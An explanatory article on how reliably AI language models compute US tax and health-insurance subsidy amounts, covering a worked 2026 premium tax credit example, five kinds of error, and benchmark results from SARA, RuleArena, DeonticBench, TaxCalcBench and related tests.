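# How reliably AI models carry out tax, health-insurance and other rule-bound legal calculations

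## What a rule-bound calculation requires and how it goes wrong

The answer to some legal questions is a number, such as the income tax a couple owes or the amount of a hospital bill an insurer must pay. Statutes, regulations and insurance contracts determine that number, so two competent people who start from the same facts should reach the same one. Many people now ask AI chatbots such questions, and researchers, tax-software firms and insurance specialists have begun to test how often the answers are right.

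A *provision* is a single rule in a statute, regulation or insurance contract, with its conditions and its effect. A *parameter* is a number that a rule uses and that the authorities often reset each year, such as a tax bracket. Getting the answer requires finding every provision that applies to the case, filling in the parameters for the right year, and doing the steps in the right order.

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It writes an answer piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text before it. Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering, which the field calls reasoning. Developers have sometimes built a chat model and a reasoning model from the same base. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) compares, among other pairs, the chat model DeepSeek-V3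 with its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1. Written steps give the model room for a long calculation and give a reader something to check. But the model predicts the steps the same way it predicts the answer, so a wrong figure in an early step usually makes the final answer wrong too.

Retrieval means looking up documents, on the web or in a fixed collection, before or while answering. It matters here because a model's training data stops at some date, so the model won't have the following year's tax table unless someone supplies it or the model finds it.

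A calculation engine is conventional software that applies coded rules and gives the same output for the same input. Commercial tax programs contain one. Economists use others, such as TAXSIM and EUROMOD, to estimate a reform's effects, and newer platforms such as OpenFisca and PolicyEngine encode statutes directly as code, as *Tax reform as a constrained optimization problem* (2025) describes. Provisions in that form are called executable rules. An engine can be small. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *2026 Premium Tax Credit Tool* (2025) accompanies an Excel file that calculates one subsidy for different incomes, families and places. Engines contain mistakes too, but each mistake recurs in the same way every time, so whoever finds it can fix it permanently.

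### A worked case: the premium tax credit in 2026

The premium tax credit is the US federal subsidy for health insurance that people buy on the marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act (ACA). The Congressional Budget Office's *Premium Tax Credit and Related Spending* (2026) defines it as the difference between a benchmark premium and a maximum contribution, which is a percentage of household income. The benchmark is the premium for the second-lowest-cost plan in the area's silver tier, one of the standard tiers of coverage.

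Take a household of four with an income of $100,000 in one of the 48 contiguous states. Suppose that they are a married couple who file a joint tax return and two dependent children, all US citizens, and that all four have marketplace coverage for the whole of 2026. *Internal Revenue Code § 36B*, the section of the tax code that creates the credit, sets the amount month by month:

monthly credit = the lesser of P and (B − c × I ÷ 12), and never below zero

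P is the premium of the plan the family bought, B the benchmark premium, I the yearly household income, and c the percentage of income the family has to contribute.

The first step is to check for other coverage. A month does not count toward the credit for anyone who could have had certain other insurance that month, such as Medicare, Medicaid or an affordable plan from an employer. In most states, Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, covers adults with incomes up to 138 percent of the poverty guideline, according to *Can AI help you shop for health insurance?*, a guide on healthinsurance.org. For four people that is about $45,500, well below this family's income. The Children's Health Insurance Program has limits that vary by state, so the children could qualify in one state and not in another.

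An offer of insurance at work can make a person ineligible for the premium tax credit. Under the IRS's *Questions and Answers on the Premium Tax Credit* (2025), an offer is affordable in 2026 if the employee's own coverage would cost no more than 9.96 percent of household income, or $9,960 a year for this family. To disqualify anyone, the plan must also pay at least 60 percent of expected costs. For the spouse and children, the affordability test uses the price of covering the whole family, so the same offer can rule out one parent and leave the other three people eligible. In this example nobody has such an offer, and no public program covers any of the four.

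The next step is the income limit, which depends on the federal poverty level (FPL), a yearly income guideline that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issues by household size. Section 36B calls for the guideline most recently published when the enrollment period opens. Enrollment for 2026 opened in the fall of 2025, before the 2026 guideline existed, so the 2025 guideline applies even though the coverage is for 2026. HHS (2025) put the figure for four people at $32,150. Eligibility ends at 400 percent of that, or $128,600. The family's $100,000 is 311 percent of the guideline, so it falls inside the limit. Alaska and Hawaii have their own, higher guidelines, so this step also depends on the state.

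The $100,000 also has to be the right kind of income, which often differs from salary. Section 36B uses modified adjusted gross income, which is the adjusted gross income on the tax return plus tax-exempt interest, untaxed Social Security benefits and certain foreign earnings. It also adds the income of any dependent who has to file a return.

Section 36B sorts incomes into tiers, and within each tier the contribution percentage rises linearly from an initial to a final value. In 2026, a household at 275 percent of FPL is halfway through a tier that runs from 8.44 to 9.96 percent, so it contributes 9.20 percent of its income. From 300 to 400 percent of FPL, the percentage stays at 9.96. The family's income is in this range, so it contributes $9,960 a year, or $830 a month. The IRS recalculates these percentages annually and published the 2026 figures in Revenue Procedure 2025-25, in its *Internal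 Revenue Bulletin* (2025).

The last step is to subtract the family's expected contribution of $9,960 from the benchmark premium. The real premium depends on the family's ages and address, but this example assumes $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year. The credit is then $24,000 − $9,960 = $14,040 a year, or $1,170 a month. If the family picks a cheaper plan at $1,000 a month, the credit is capped at that plan's price, $12,000 a year.

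These parameters change often. From 2021 through 2025, Congress suspended the 400 percent limit and lowered the contributions. Those changes expired on January 1, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Health Insurance Premium Tax Credit and Cost-Sharing Reductions*, 2026). They were still expired as enrollment for 2027 approached, according to *9 Things to Watch for the 2027 ACA Open Enrollment Period* (2026) from KFF, a health policy research organization. For 2027, the contribution rises again under the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-26* (2026), and the income limit changes with the new HHS guideline of $33,000 for four people (HHS, 2026).

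| Parameter | 2025 coverage | 2026 coverage | 2027 coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income limit, household of four | none | $128,600 | $132,000 |
| Contribution at 300–400% of FPL | 6.0% rising to 8.5% | 9.96% | 10.22% |
| Employer coverage is affordable up to | 9.02% of income | 9.96% of income | 10.22% of income |

A real user would probably ask a much shorter question, such as "We are a family of four making $100,000. What subsidy do we get?" Those facts determine the family's contribution if the year and state are also known and the $100,000 is the type of income the rules use. Calculating the credit also requires the family's ages, address, chosen plan and any offers of health coverage through a job. A correct reply could give the formula or ask for the missing facts. It could also be an *abstention*, which means declining to give a number because the facts do not determine one.

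### Five kinds of error

An *invented assumption* is a fact that the user never stated but the model uses in its calculation. The benchmark premium is an obvious example. If the model assumes $20,000 when the true figure is $24,000, the credit comes out $4,000 too low. Assuming that neither parent is offered health coverage through work can cause a larger error. If one parent could get adequate family coverage at work for $9,960 a year or less, the true credit is zero and the model's answer is too high by the full $14,040. Stating the assumption greatly limits the damage because the user can then correct it.

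A *missed provision* is a rule that applies to the case but that the model leaves out. If the family bought the $1,000 plan and the model omits the cap at the actual premium, it reports $14,040 instead of $12,000. A model could also miss the rule that a couple filing separate returns generally gets no credit. These errors are hard to spot because every line of the written working can be correct even though a step is missing.

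An *outdated parameter* is a number from the wrong year. The easiest one to use by mistake here is 9.5 percent, the original top contribution rate, which still appears in the text of section 36B above a clause requiring annual adjustment. It gives a contribution of $9,500 and a credit of $14,500, which is $460 too much. The expired 2021–2025 table causes a larger error. At 311 percent of FPL, it gives a rate of about 6.28 percent and a credit roughly $3,680 too high.

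A parameter can also be wrong because it is too new. Using the 2026 guideline of $33,000 raises the income limit from the correct $128,600 to $132,000. The family with $100,000 still gets the correct credit, because their income only moves from 311 to 303 percent of FPL and the contribution is flat across that range. But a family with $130,000 would get a credit of $11,052 when the correct amount is zero. A right answer on one case is therefore fairly weak evidence that the method was right.

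An *unreliable source* is a document the model relies on that misstates the law or presents another year's law as current. Such pages are easy to find. TaxSlayer's *How do I answer the question about my income*, a help page from a tax-software company, lists the 2026 poverty guideline for four people as $32,750, but the official figure is $33,000. With the wrong figure, a family of four earning $131,500 would appear to be over the 400 percent limit for 2027 when it is actually under it. The page also says eligibility is not strictly limited to incomes between 100 and 400 percent of FPL, which is true for 2025 tax returns but would mislead a reader about the upper limit for 2026 coverage. ACA Subsidy Guide's *2026 Premium Tax Credit Calculator* wrongly states that the 400 percent cutoff no longer exists in 2026.

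This category overlaps with the previous one, since an outdated number often comes from an outdated page, but the two are still worth separating. A model can produce 9.5 percent from its training without consulting any source. It can also get that figure from section 36B, a highly authoritative text, by reading the table without looking up the adjustment. Restricting the model to official sources would not prevent either error.

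*Faulty combination or arithmetic* means that the model has the right rules and numbers but combines them incorrectly. A crude example is subtracting the yearly contribution of $9,960 from the monthly premium of $2,000 and concluding that no credit is due. A subtler error involves family size. If one parent has affordable coverage at work, the benchmark premium covers only the other three people, but the poverty guideline is still the one for a family of four. Using three for both would put the income limit at $106,600 and wrongly deny the credit to a family of four earning $110,000.

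### Applying, recalling and finding the rules

How many of these errors a model can make depends on what it has to do itself. Tests differ a good deal in what they leave to the model, and they often mix tasks that are better kept separate.

The narrowest task is to apply rules that someone else has supplied. In one setting, *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* gives the model, in plain text, all the relevant sections of the statutes, the facts of a case and a question about one person's tax. The model can still miss a provision, invent a fact or combine the rules and facts incorrectly. But it is unlikely to use an outdated parameter or an unreliable web page, because the test's builders have already chosen the sources and the year.

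A calculation may also require a model to recall rules from training. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a test from the tax-software company Column Tax, had models calculate tax returns for 2024 themselves, without a calculation engine. When a line is wrong in a test of this kind, the model may never have learned the right bracket, or it may have known the bracket but misapplied it. The score alone does not show which error occurred.

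A chatbot with web search has to find the rules. It must work out what to search for, which pages are reliable, and whether anything is still missing when the search appears to have succeeded.

What a model must do to calculate the family's $9,960 depends on the material it has. If it is given section 36B, the revenue procedure and the HHS notice, it needs to pick the right row of a table and do one multiplication. Without documents, it needs to have learned the 9.96 percent figure in training, which is impossible if its training data ended before the IRS published the figure in the summer of 2025. With a search tool, it may find the revenue procedure, or it may find the calculator page that wrongly says there is no cutoff. A high score on tests that supply the rules is therefore evidence that a model can read and apply law, but by itself it is weak evidence of how the model will perform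 when a member of the public types in a question.

A test compares each output with a *reference answer*, the answer treated as correct, which comes from experts or a calculation engine. (For TaxCalcBench, human experts created the cases and Column Tax's engine verified them.) When the answer is text rather than a number, researchers sometimes use a *model judge*, a second language model that grades the first. *Item accuracy* is the share of single lines, fields or rule judgments that are right. *Whole-case accuracy* is the share of cases in which every scored item is right, which matters to people filing returns because they need the whole return to be correct. It can be much lower than item accuracy. If a model gets each of a return's 20 scored lines right 95 percent of the time, independently, it gets the whole return right only about 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). In practice errors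 cluster, because a wrong income figure makes the lines below it wrong too, so more returns are entirely correct than this calculation predicts for the same item accuracy.

### Why a wrong number is hard to notice

An incorrect credit of $14,500 looks as plausible as the correct $14,040. Someone without training has no reference answer to compare it with, and the response shows the usual signs of competence, with the correct name of the credit, a sensible order of steps and a result of about the right size. Checking the arithmetic does not help much, since 9.5 percent of $100,000 is $9,500 even if 9.5 percent is the wrong rate. The healthinsurance.org guide warns that AI answers can sound convincing even when they are wrong, and in calculations like this one the working can be as convincing as the tone.

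A small mistake can also cause a large error in the result. With the hypothetical benchmark of $24,000, a family of four with an income of $128,600 gets a credit of about $11,190. With one dollar more, it gets no credit. Near that limit, a small mistake about which income counts or which year's guideline applies can determine whether the family gets the full $11,190 or nothing.

Errors are often corrected late. When a family applies for coverage, the marketplace estimates the credit itself, which will catch some errors that began with a chatbot. But the estimate relies on the income and other facts that the family reports in advance. The government pays the estimated credit to the insurer during the year, and the family compares it with the credit actually due on its next tax return. For most earlier years, a cap limited how much households below 400 percent of FPL had to repay, but the IRS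 explains that there is no cap from 2026. For example, a couple who expect to earn $120,000 might take the credit in advance, then accept extra work because a chatbot told them the limit was $132,000. If they end 2026 with $130,000, they have to repay the whole credit, about $12,000 in this example, and they may not find out until they prepare their return in 2027.

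## Tests in which the model is given the statute

If the law is in the prompt, the model doesn't have to recall or find it, so a wrong answer usually means the model misapplied it.

Most models were trained on the real tax code, so a model given the statute could still answer correctly from memory. To address this, researchers have simplified real statutes, changed the numbers in them, or made up new statutes.

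### SARA

*A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) introduced SARA (StAtutory Reasoning Assessment), the test that most later work uses. SARA is based on nine sections of the US tax code, which cover tax rates, marital status, dependents, deductions, exemptions and the federal unemployment tax that employers pay. The researchers shortened these sections to about 16 pages by removing very specialized rules, such as those on employing sailors, and every reference to a section outside the nine. The remaining text still has much of what makes tax law hard to read, including exceptions, date ranges and rules that apply another rule with one of its numbers changed.

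SARA has 276 yes/no cases. For each subsection, the researchers wrote one short story in which it applies and one in which it doesn't. In one case, Alice and Bob are married and file jointly, and Bob has no income. Alice can't claim an exemption for Bob under section 151(b), because that subsection covers only couples who do not file a joint return.

Another 100 cases end with the question of how much tax someone owes. The researchers made these by combining pairs of the yes/no stories, so several provisions usually matter at once. To get reference answers, they translated the statutes and the cases by hand into a computer program, which answers all 376 cases correctly.

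In the tax case numbered 9, Alice and Bob married in 2012 and have a son, Charlie, born in 2017. In 2018 they earned $36,991 and $41,990, filed jointly and took the standard deduction. Bob lived separately from 2017 to 2019, and Alice paid 40 percent of the cost of the home where she and Charlie lived. The calculation goes like this:

1. Section 7703 treats some spouses who live apart as unmarried, but only if they file separately and pay more than half the cost of the household. Alice meets neither condition, so the couple counts as married.
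2. Their combined income is $78,981.
3. The standard deduction for a joint return in 2018 is $24,000, and personal exemptions are zero that year. This leaves taxable income of $54,981.
4. For this income, SARA's rate table for joint returns gives $5,535 plus 28 percent of the amount above $36,900. The tax is $5,535 + 0.28 × $18,081 = $10,597.68, which SARA rounds to $10,598.

A real couple with these facts would have owed $6,216.72. Congress had cut the rates for 2018, but SARA's text leaves out the subsection with the lower rates. It keeps the larger standard deduction from the same reform, so the test combines rules that were never in force together.

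In March 2023, OpenAI used case 9 in the livestream that introduced GPT-4. The presenter pasted in SARA's statutes, and GPT-4 answered $10,597.68, which OpenAI treated as the couple's correct 2018 tax. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) recognized their test case and repeated the demonstration in *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* With SARA's text, they got the same wrong figure every time. When they restored the missing subsection, GPT-4 gave the correct $6,216.72. GPT-4 had followed the text it was given, and its answer did not warn that the text was out of date.

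### GPT-3 and GPT-4

The language models of 2020 did about as well on SARA as guessing. Three years later, the same researchers tested the most capable version of GPT-3, the model line before GPT-4, on 100 of the yes/no cases. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) reports a best score of 71 percent, compared with 38 percent for the same prompt without the statute.

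GPT-4 answered 67 percent of the 276 yes/no cases correctly. In the 100 cases that asked for an amount of tax, it came within a dollar of the correct figure in 31, within 1 percent in 46 and within 10 percent in 76, and it declined to answer two. Blair-Stanek and colleagues then read GPT-4's working in the 22 cases where it was off by 10 percent or more. They found no arithmetic mistakes; every error was a misreading of the statute. In ten cases GPT-4 took a rule that sets the personal exemption to zero from 2018 to 2025 and applied it to earlier years. In two it ignored the unemployment tax, even though it had been given the statute and the taxpayer was clearly paying wages subject to the tax.

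### Reading the text or remembering it

GPT-3 had some knowledge of the real tax code but was often wrong about what a given section contained. To test it without that knowledge, Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote a program that generates statutes from nonsense words. In one of these, a "rolang" is any soultratessly or any parkinse, and later subsections define those two words using other nonsense words. Alexis is a portle, which is a kind of parkinse. A careful reader can tell that the subsection defining "soultratessly" doesn't apply to Alexis.

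GPT-3 answered 78 percent of such questions correctly for the simplest statutes, where guessing would get 50 percent. It scored 66 to 77 percent when the definitions had more branches or more levels. In nearly all its mistakes, GPT-3 answered that a subsection applied when it did not. Two solved examples in the prompt raised the score to 100 percent on the simplest statutes but only to 81 percent on the largest. Misremembering the tax code therefore can't explain all of GPT-3's trouble with SARA, which came at least partly from difficulty reading rules.

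A concern with newer models is that they may remember SARA's cases and answers from training, because SARA has been on the internet since 2020. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) first measured this with a multiple-choice quiz in which models had to pick SARA's original wording from a set of close paraphrases. After a correction for guessing, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 90 percent and OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored between 25 and 29 percent.

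The researchers then changed the numbers in the statutes, in the cases, or in both, and recalculated the reference answers. The table gives the percentage of tax cases that each model got exactly right when the prompt included the statutes.

| Model | Original SARA | Statutes changed | Cases changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82 | 77 | 72 | 66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81 | 75 | 74 | 73 |
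| GPT-5 | 80 | 77 | 76 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 68 | 65 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70 | 66 | 61 | 54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42 | 49 | 38 | 32 |

With about 100 cases, a five-point difference for one model could easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why ten of the twelve models did worse when both the statutes and the cases changed. Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination (test material in the training data) substantially inflates the published scores.

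This seems somewhat too strong for the tax cases. A model that mostly repeated memorized answers would have got most of the altered cases wrong, because those answers no longer applied, but GPT-5.1 still got two thirds of them exactly right. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the new numbers made a case harder, for instance by making a different rule apply. A reasonable guess is that familiarity adds 5 to 15 points to the stronger models' scores and that the rest comes from actually reading the statute.

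### How much reasoning helps

Models that work through the steps before answering do better on SARA's tax cases. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* compares chat and reasoning models built from the same base by the number of exactly correct answers out of 100. DeepSeek-V3 got 22 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, got 74. Meta's Llama 3.3 got 9 and its reasoning counterpart got 43. The gain was smaller for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (48) and o3 (56), which probably also share a base.

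In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested six models on 91 SARA tax cases with no missing or conflicting facts added. They gave each model the statute and required it to return a single number, or a blank if the facts did not determine one. The first four models in the table reasoned step by step before answering, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, run in their default settings, answered directly.

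| Model | Within 1% | Within 5% | Within 10% | Within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88 | 93 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 90 | 93 | 93 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82 | 88 | 92 | 95 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 81 | 89 | 89 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 21 | 30 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 12 | 18 | 32 |

(These are percentages of cases, rounded to whole numbers. The figures for 10 percent are averages of three runs and the others come from one run.)

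The two low scores mostly measure how well a model can state a tax bill without writing out the calculation, so they should not be read as a ranking of the models. GPT-5.2 came within 1 percent on only about 7 percent of these cases, but it got 73 percent of SARA's tax cases exactly right when Kordjamshidi and colleagues ran it with a medium amount of reasoning. Even GPT-4 in 2023, which was not a reasoning model, came within 1 percent on 46 of 100 cases, because it was prompted to write out every calculation. Sadowski and Chudziak acknowledge that their one-number format may leave a direct-answer model little room to do the arithmetic.

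This still matters because software that calls a model in the background may well need only a number, and whoever builds it can turn reasoning off, or never turn it on, to save time and money. The direct answers were also hard to recognize as bad because they were plausible dollar amounts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 left only 16.5 percent of the cases blank.

### Why 10 percent is too loose for a tax return

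The tolerance comes from the original SARA paper, in which Holzenberger and colleagues counted an answer as right if it was off by less than 10 percent of the true tax or $5,000, whichever was larger. They took this from the rule that defines a "substantial" understatement of income tax, which can bring a penalty of 20 percent of the underpaid amount. For Alice and Bob in case 9, any answer between about $5,600 and $15,600 counts as right. That includes the real-world figure of $6,217, although it comes from a different rate table.

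Later studies used a stricter standard, dropping the $5,000 tolerance and keeping the 10 percent one. A model could still misstate the couple's taxable income by more than $3,700 in either direction and be marked correct. The penalty rule itself does not permit errors below its threshold. A taxpayer who underpays by 8 percent still owes the rest, and one who overpays by 8 percent loses the excess unless someone notices the mistake.

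A loose tolerance can also hide a missed provision. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) includes a SARA case in which Alice, a widow with an income of $236,422, also paid six farm workers $5,012 each. She owes $68,844, including $1,804 in unemployment tax, which is 6 percent of the wages. A model that leaves out only the unemployment tax is off by 2.6 percent, so its answer counts as right at tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 percent and as wrong only at 1 percent.

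Exact scores therefore matter most to someone filing a return. The highest in the studies described here is 82 percent when the model does the calculation itself, though Kordjamshidi and colleagues reached 90 percent by having a model translate the case into a program for other software to run. Even exact scores don't show how expensive the remaining errors are. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* estimates this by counting the full amount of any overpayment and 20 percent of any substantial underpayment as a cost. GPT-4.1 gave 48 exact answers out of 100, at an average cost of $533 per return. The reasoning model o3 gave 56, but its average cost was $6,432. SARA's tax bills run as high as $2.2 million, so a few bad answers on large bills can outweigh many good ones on small bills. GPT-5 gave 76 exact answers at an average cost of $299, slightly more than the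 $270 that the average American spends on filing. With only 100 cases these averages are very uncertain, but they show that a higher exact score does not always mean a lower cost.

### RuleArena and DeonticBench

SARA uses one small rulebook, and two other tests are broader. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) has 95 real rules and 816 problems about American Airlines baggage fees, player transactions in the NBA basketball league, and US income tax. The rules in a prompt can run to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words), about three times the length of SARA's statutes. The problems come in three levels of difficulty, with more bags in the harder baggage problems and more forms in the harder tax problems.

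RuleArena's scores are out of date, since all its models date from 2024, but unlike most tests it measured more than the accuracy of the final answer. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to extract from each response which rules the tested model had applied and whether it had applied them correctly. The results include an extreme gap between item accuracy and whole-case accuracy. On the easiest tax problems, Llama 3.1 70B applied 99 percent of the relevant rules, and 83 percent of its rule applications were correct, but its final answer was right only 1 percent of the time.

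On baggage fees, models erred mainly by missing provisions. Without a solved example in the prompt, the models other than OpenAI's o1-preview applied only 54 to 70 percent of the relevant rules. The early reasoning model o1-preview applied 86 to 89 percent, but its final answers were right on only 54 percent of the easiest problems and 21 percent of the hardest. On the NBA rules, models confused similar rules meant for different situations.

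DeonticBench (April 2026) combines SARA, the baggage problems from RuleArena, questions on state housing law, and a new set of immigration appeals, 6,232 tasks in total. Dou and colleagues report scores only for a hard subset. To choose it, they ran o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice on every problem, kept those with at least one failure, and had people remove the noisy or ambiguous ones. An amount counts as correct if it is within a dollar of the right answer. The table shows the best result among eight general-purpose models answering directly.

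| Task | All tasks | Average length of rules, in tokens | Hard tasks | Best direct score on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA, amount of tax | 100 | 6,118 | 35 | 41% |
| Airline baggage fees | 300 | 3,626 | 80 | 38% |
| SARA, yes/no | 276 | 6,118 | 30 | 70 |
| Immigration appeals | 242 | 436 | 28 | 72 |
| State housing law | 5,314 | 2,219 | 78 | 32 |

The last three scores use a different measure, macro F1, which averages performance on the "yes" and "no" cases. Coin flips would score about 50 on an evenly balanced set.

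These scores are much lower than those for SARA as a whole, mainly because the test set consists of problems that models had already failed. This selection especially lowers the scores of the three models whose failures were used to choose the problems. With 35 tax cases, the margin of error is also around 15 points either way. The housing score is worse than random guessing, so the selection must have favored questions where models tend to give the answer marked wrong. Some of the reference answers may be debatable. In the housing example that Dou and colleagues print, the question is whether municipal courts in Michigan are the first to hear eviction cases, and the reference answer is yes. A careful reader could answer no, because the supplied statute also gives jurisdiction to the district court and names the municipal court as a proper place to start where no district court operates.

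The error analysis covers hard problems that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt when they wrote their reasoning as a program. For SARA's tax amounts, with no solved examples in the prompt, 52 percent of the errors involved wrong facts, such as the wrong filing status or a child wrongly treated as a dependent. Another 35 percent involved wrong rules, and 13 percent were mistakes with arithmetic or thresholds. In housing law, more than 93 percent of the errors involved wrong rules. For baggage fees, at least three quarters of the errors were numerical, including mistakes in working out which bags should travel free to keep the total lowest.

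Dou and colleagues also varied how much reasoning the models did on the hard tax cases, and more reasoning did not consistently help. Together with the results on SARA as a whole, this suggests that most of the benefit comes from doing some reasoning rather than none. A model that has misread which rule applies can still get the wrong answer after reasoning for longer.

### Finding the law, yearly changes and real facts

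Even a perfect score on SARA would not show that a model can do most of a tax adviser's job. Everything the model needs is in 16 pages, and no section refers to anything outside them. To calculate the premium tax credit, by contrast, an adviser has to know to consult three separate documents.

SARA also doesn't test whether a model uses the law for the right year. It uses a fixed version of the law, so a model can't lose points for applying an old bracket that is printed in the prompt. In OpenAI's livestream, the model read its document well, but the document was out of date and the answer was about 70 percent too high.

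SARA's facts are also much tidier than a real client's. The cases leave out things a tax preparer would ask about, such as age, blindness and adjustments to income. The reference answers are correct only if nothing unstated matters, so a model has to assume this to score well. With a real taxpayer, that assumption would be unfounded, because the taxpayer may be 67 and not have thought to mention it. Real clients also contradict themselves. When Sadowski and Chudziak added conflicting facts to SARA cases, the four models that had scored 89 to 97 percent usually gave a number anyway.

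## Tests on complete tax returns

Each SARA case contains one question, and the prompt includes the statute needed to answer it. A US tax return has dozens of lines spread over several forms, and many of the lines are calculated from earlier ones. People who prepare returns also work mostly from forms, instructions and tables, not from the tax code.

### TaxCalcBench

*TaxCalcBench* dates from July 2025, and Column Tax knew of no earlier test of this kind. It has 51 fairly simple, invented federal returns for 2024. The taxpayers live in states without an income tax, such as Florida and Texas. They have wages, self-employment income or investments, and some claim credits for children or childcare.

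Filing a return involves collecting documents, entering the information and calculating the result. Column Tax tested only the calculation. It supplied every input in structured form, such as the amount in each box of a W-2 (an employer's yearly wage statement), so the models didn't have to read documents or ask for facts. The prompt also listed the lines of Form 1040, the main income tax form, with short instructions for each. Column Tax scored the lines that most affect the tax owed or refunded.

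The table shows each model's best result at any reasoning setting, in percent. Column Tax ran every return four times at each setting.

| Model | Returns exactly right | Returns with every line within $5 | Lines exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32 | 52 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27 | 43 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26 | 41 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23 | 38 | 77 |

Claude Opus 4 got 8 percent of returns right at its lowest reasoning setting and 27 percent at the second highest. Gemini 2.5 Pro got between 28 and 32 percent right at every setting. Column Tax attributes the failures to misuse of the tax table, other calculation errors, and wrong decisions about who qualifies for a credit or deduction.

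In 2024, a head of household (roughly, an unmarried person supporting a relative at home) paid 10 percent on the first $16,550 of taxable income and 12 percent on the next part. For a taxable income of $26,000, these rates give $1,655 + $1,134 = $2,789, which is what Claude Opus 4 answered. But the IRS tells everyone with a taxable income below $100,000 to look up the tax in a table, which in this range has one row for every $50 of income. For everyone in the row from $26,000 to $26,050, the table lists $2,792, the tax on the middle of the row, $26,025. The model's answer is therefore $3 too low.

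Failing a return over $3 may not show much about whether a model can do taxes. Allowing a $5 tolerance raised the scores by 15 to 20 points, so small discrepancies account for 20 to 29 percent of the failed returns, depending on the model. The tolerance probably still fails a few returns with harmless differences, because the formula and the table can differ by $5.50 in the 22 percent bracket. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by more than $5 somewhere on 48 percent of the returns, and rounding explains few of those. The lenient score is fairer for somebody who wants an estimate, but somebody filing a return needs the figure from the table.

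The other calculation errors are more serious. In one case, a single person had received the premium tax credit in advance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, at its highest reasoning setting, divided the person's income of $28,125 by the 2024 poverty guideline of $15,060 instead of the 2023 guideline of $14,580, which applies to 2024 coverage. The model also made up line numbers for the form, and its mistakes carried over to the main return. The correct result was a repayment of $69.

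Column Tax reports that models consistently got eligibility wrong for the Child Tax Credit and the Earned Income Tax Credit, which both have complicated conditions.

Models sometimes put a correct amount in the wrong place. In one case, a taxpayer earned $1,222 in interest and paid a $1,212 penalty for withdrawing savings early. Claude Sonnet 4 subtracted the penalty from the interest and reported $10 of interest. It should have reported the full $1,222 as interest and deducted the penalty on a separate schedule. Adjusted gross income is the same either way, so a return can contain this mistake and still end with the right tax.

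### Newer models on the same kind of return

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, tested much newer models on TaxCalcBench cases for tax year 2025. The paper is mainly about having models translate tax forms into programs, but for comparison, four models also worked out the returns directly, and three of them repeated the task with web search. The scores are again percentages.

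| Model | Web search | Returns exactly right | Returns right, lenient | Lines exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | no | 38 | 54 | 83.2 |
| GPT-6 | yes | 66 | 78 | 88.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | no | 40 | 50 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | yes | 64 | 76 | 89.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | no | 40 | 50 | 83.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | yes | 48 | 64 | 84.4 |
| Kimi K3 | no | 6 | 12 | 64.5 |

(All the scores for whole returns are multiples of 2 percent. That fits 50 returns, not the 51 that Han and colleagues mention.)

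Without search, the best models of fall 2026 did only slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro had done on the 2024 returns, probably because their training data didn't cover the 2025 rules well enough. Congress changed several of those rules in the middle of 2025, including the limit on the deduction for state and local taxes, which rose to $40,000. Column Tax had avoided this problem in its test by using only models whose training data ran into 2025 and so could include the complete rules for 2024.

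Search helped GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 a lot, which also suggests that missing knowledge caused much of the problem. It helped Claude Fable 5.1 less, and Han and colleagues do not explain why. With about 50 returns, each score has a margin of error of around 13 points, so GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 are effectively tied. Even with search, 12 to 16 percent of the returns were right only under the lenient standard. This could be because the models still use the formula instead of the table, but there is no breakdown of the errors to confirm it.

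### Getting the same return right every time

Unlike a calculation engine, a language model may give different answers when run repeatedly on the same input. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the share of tasks that a model gets right in all of k attempts. (The similar-looking pass@k is the share it gets right in at least one of k attempts, so it goes up with more attempts.) In *TaxCalcBench*, pass^k fell as k increased from one to four, so models got some returns right on one run and wrong on another.

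Rivet's *TaxBench* (2026) appears to show a much larger drop. Rivet is an accounting firm that sells AI-based tax services, and its test has over 500 prompts drawn from client work, which are single questions rather than full returns. For example, a taxpayer with an income of $28,050 spends $15,000 on care for a four-year-old, and the model has to give the maximum childcare credit. Only $3,000 of the expenses count, and the rate at this income is 28 percent, so the answer is $840. Many models apply the $3,000 limit but use the more familiar 20 percent rate, which gives $600.

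GPT-5.4 Pro, the best model in Rivet's tests, answered 77.2 percent of calculation questions correctly on the first attempt, but only 27.5 percent correctly five times in a row. Rivet concludes that even the strongest models fail at least once in five attempts on most questions.

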